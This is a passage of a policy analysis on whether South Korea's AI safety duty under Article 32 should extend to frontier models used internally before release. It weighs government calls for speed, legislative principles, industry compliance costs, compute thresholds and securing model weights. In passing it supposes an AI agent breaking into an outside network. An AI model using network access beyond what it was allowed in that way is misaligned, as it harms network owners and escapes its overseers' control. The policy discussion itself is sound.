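Kang Ji-won's bank example adds another consideration, the interests of people outside the company. ZDNet Korea reports that Kang also advised companies to check risks from the planning stage rather than leave everything to a legal review just before launch. This supports a duty that applies before release, though Kang was discussing loans and hiring, not research models.

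The government is wary of anything that might slow research. Bae Kyung-hoon, the deputy prime minister who heads the ministry, wrote on 16 September 2026 that Korea should press the accelerator on AI research and industrial use but have working brakes. Bae argued that a leading country moderating its speed is quite different from a country that is catching up choosing to slow down. 박 (2026) interpreted this in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지* as an official commitment to speed up, with plans that include a national frontier model.

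Bae's statement leaves open whether restrictions should apply before a model is released. A ban on large training runs would clearly contradict it, but requiring developers to assess an agent before giving it access to outside networks would not. If Korea builds a frontier model, it may be the first Korean model for which this question matters in practice.

The government's legislative principles of November 2026 are a more specific obstacle. 김 reports that, under these principles, new rules for companies should clarify existing standards rather than add duties. The exception is fast legislation when AI misuse creates a real danger to life, physical safety or basic rights that existing laws cannot handle. Supporters of covering internal use could present their amendment as a clarification of Article 32. That would be fair for a company that already sells AI, because the text leaves open whether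 its internal use is covered, but a laboratory that releases nothing would gain a duty it clearly does not have now.

Industry is mostly concerned about the cost of compliance. BSA warns that companies may prepare documents, risk assessments and reporting procedures for rules that the ministry then replaces, and that another layer of rules would make the law harder to follow. BSA makes no separate argument about research, but research staff would face the same burden if the safety duty covered their models. They would also have to describe unreleased work to a ministry that runs a competition among Korean model developers, so confidentiality would matter.

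The burden would depend mainly on the threshold. A training run of 10^26 FLOPs is so large that no laboratory would have to report dozens of experiments. The objection about research would become much stronger if the study group lowered the threshold or if the state could designate models of any size.

Jung Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, told the same seminar as Kang Ji-won that lawmakers should not add a rule merely because they expect a problem, and should first assess whether it would reduce the risk and what it would cost, ZDNet Korea reported. No such assessment of a rule on internal AI is known to exist. Park would go further and regulate particular uses of AI, not the technology itself, through the laws for each sector. Korea already has a network security law for cases where an agent breaks into a network, but that law does not require the owner to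 assess the agent beforehand.

The case for covering internal use is strongest for very large models that a company runs regularly as agents with access to outside systems, and weakest for experiments on isolated machines. A rule could reflect this difference by starting the safety duty when regular internal use begins instead of on the first day of training. Such a rule would not cover the theft of a model that was not yet in use, so the law would need a separate duty for developers to secure the weights, as in California.
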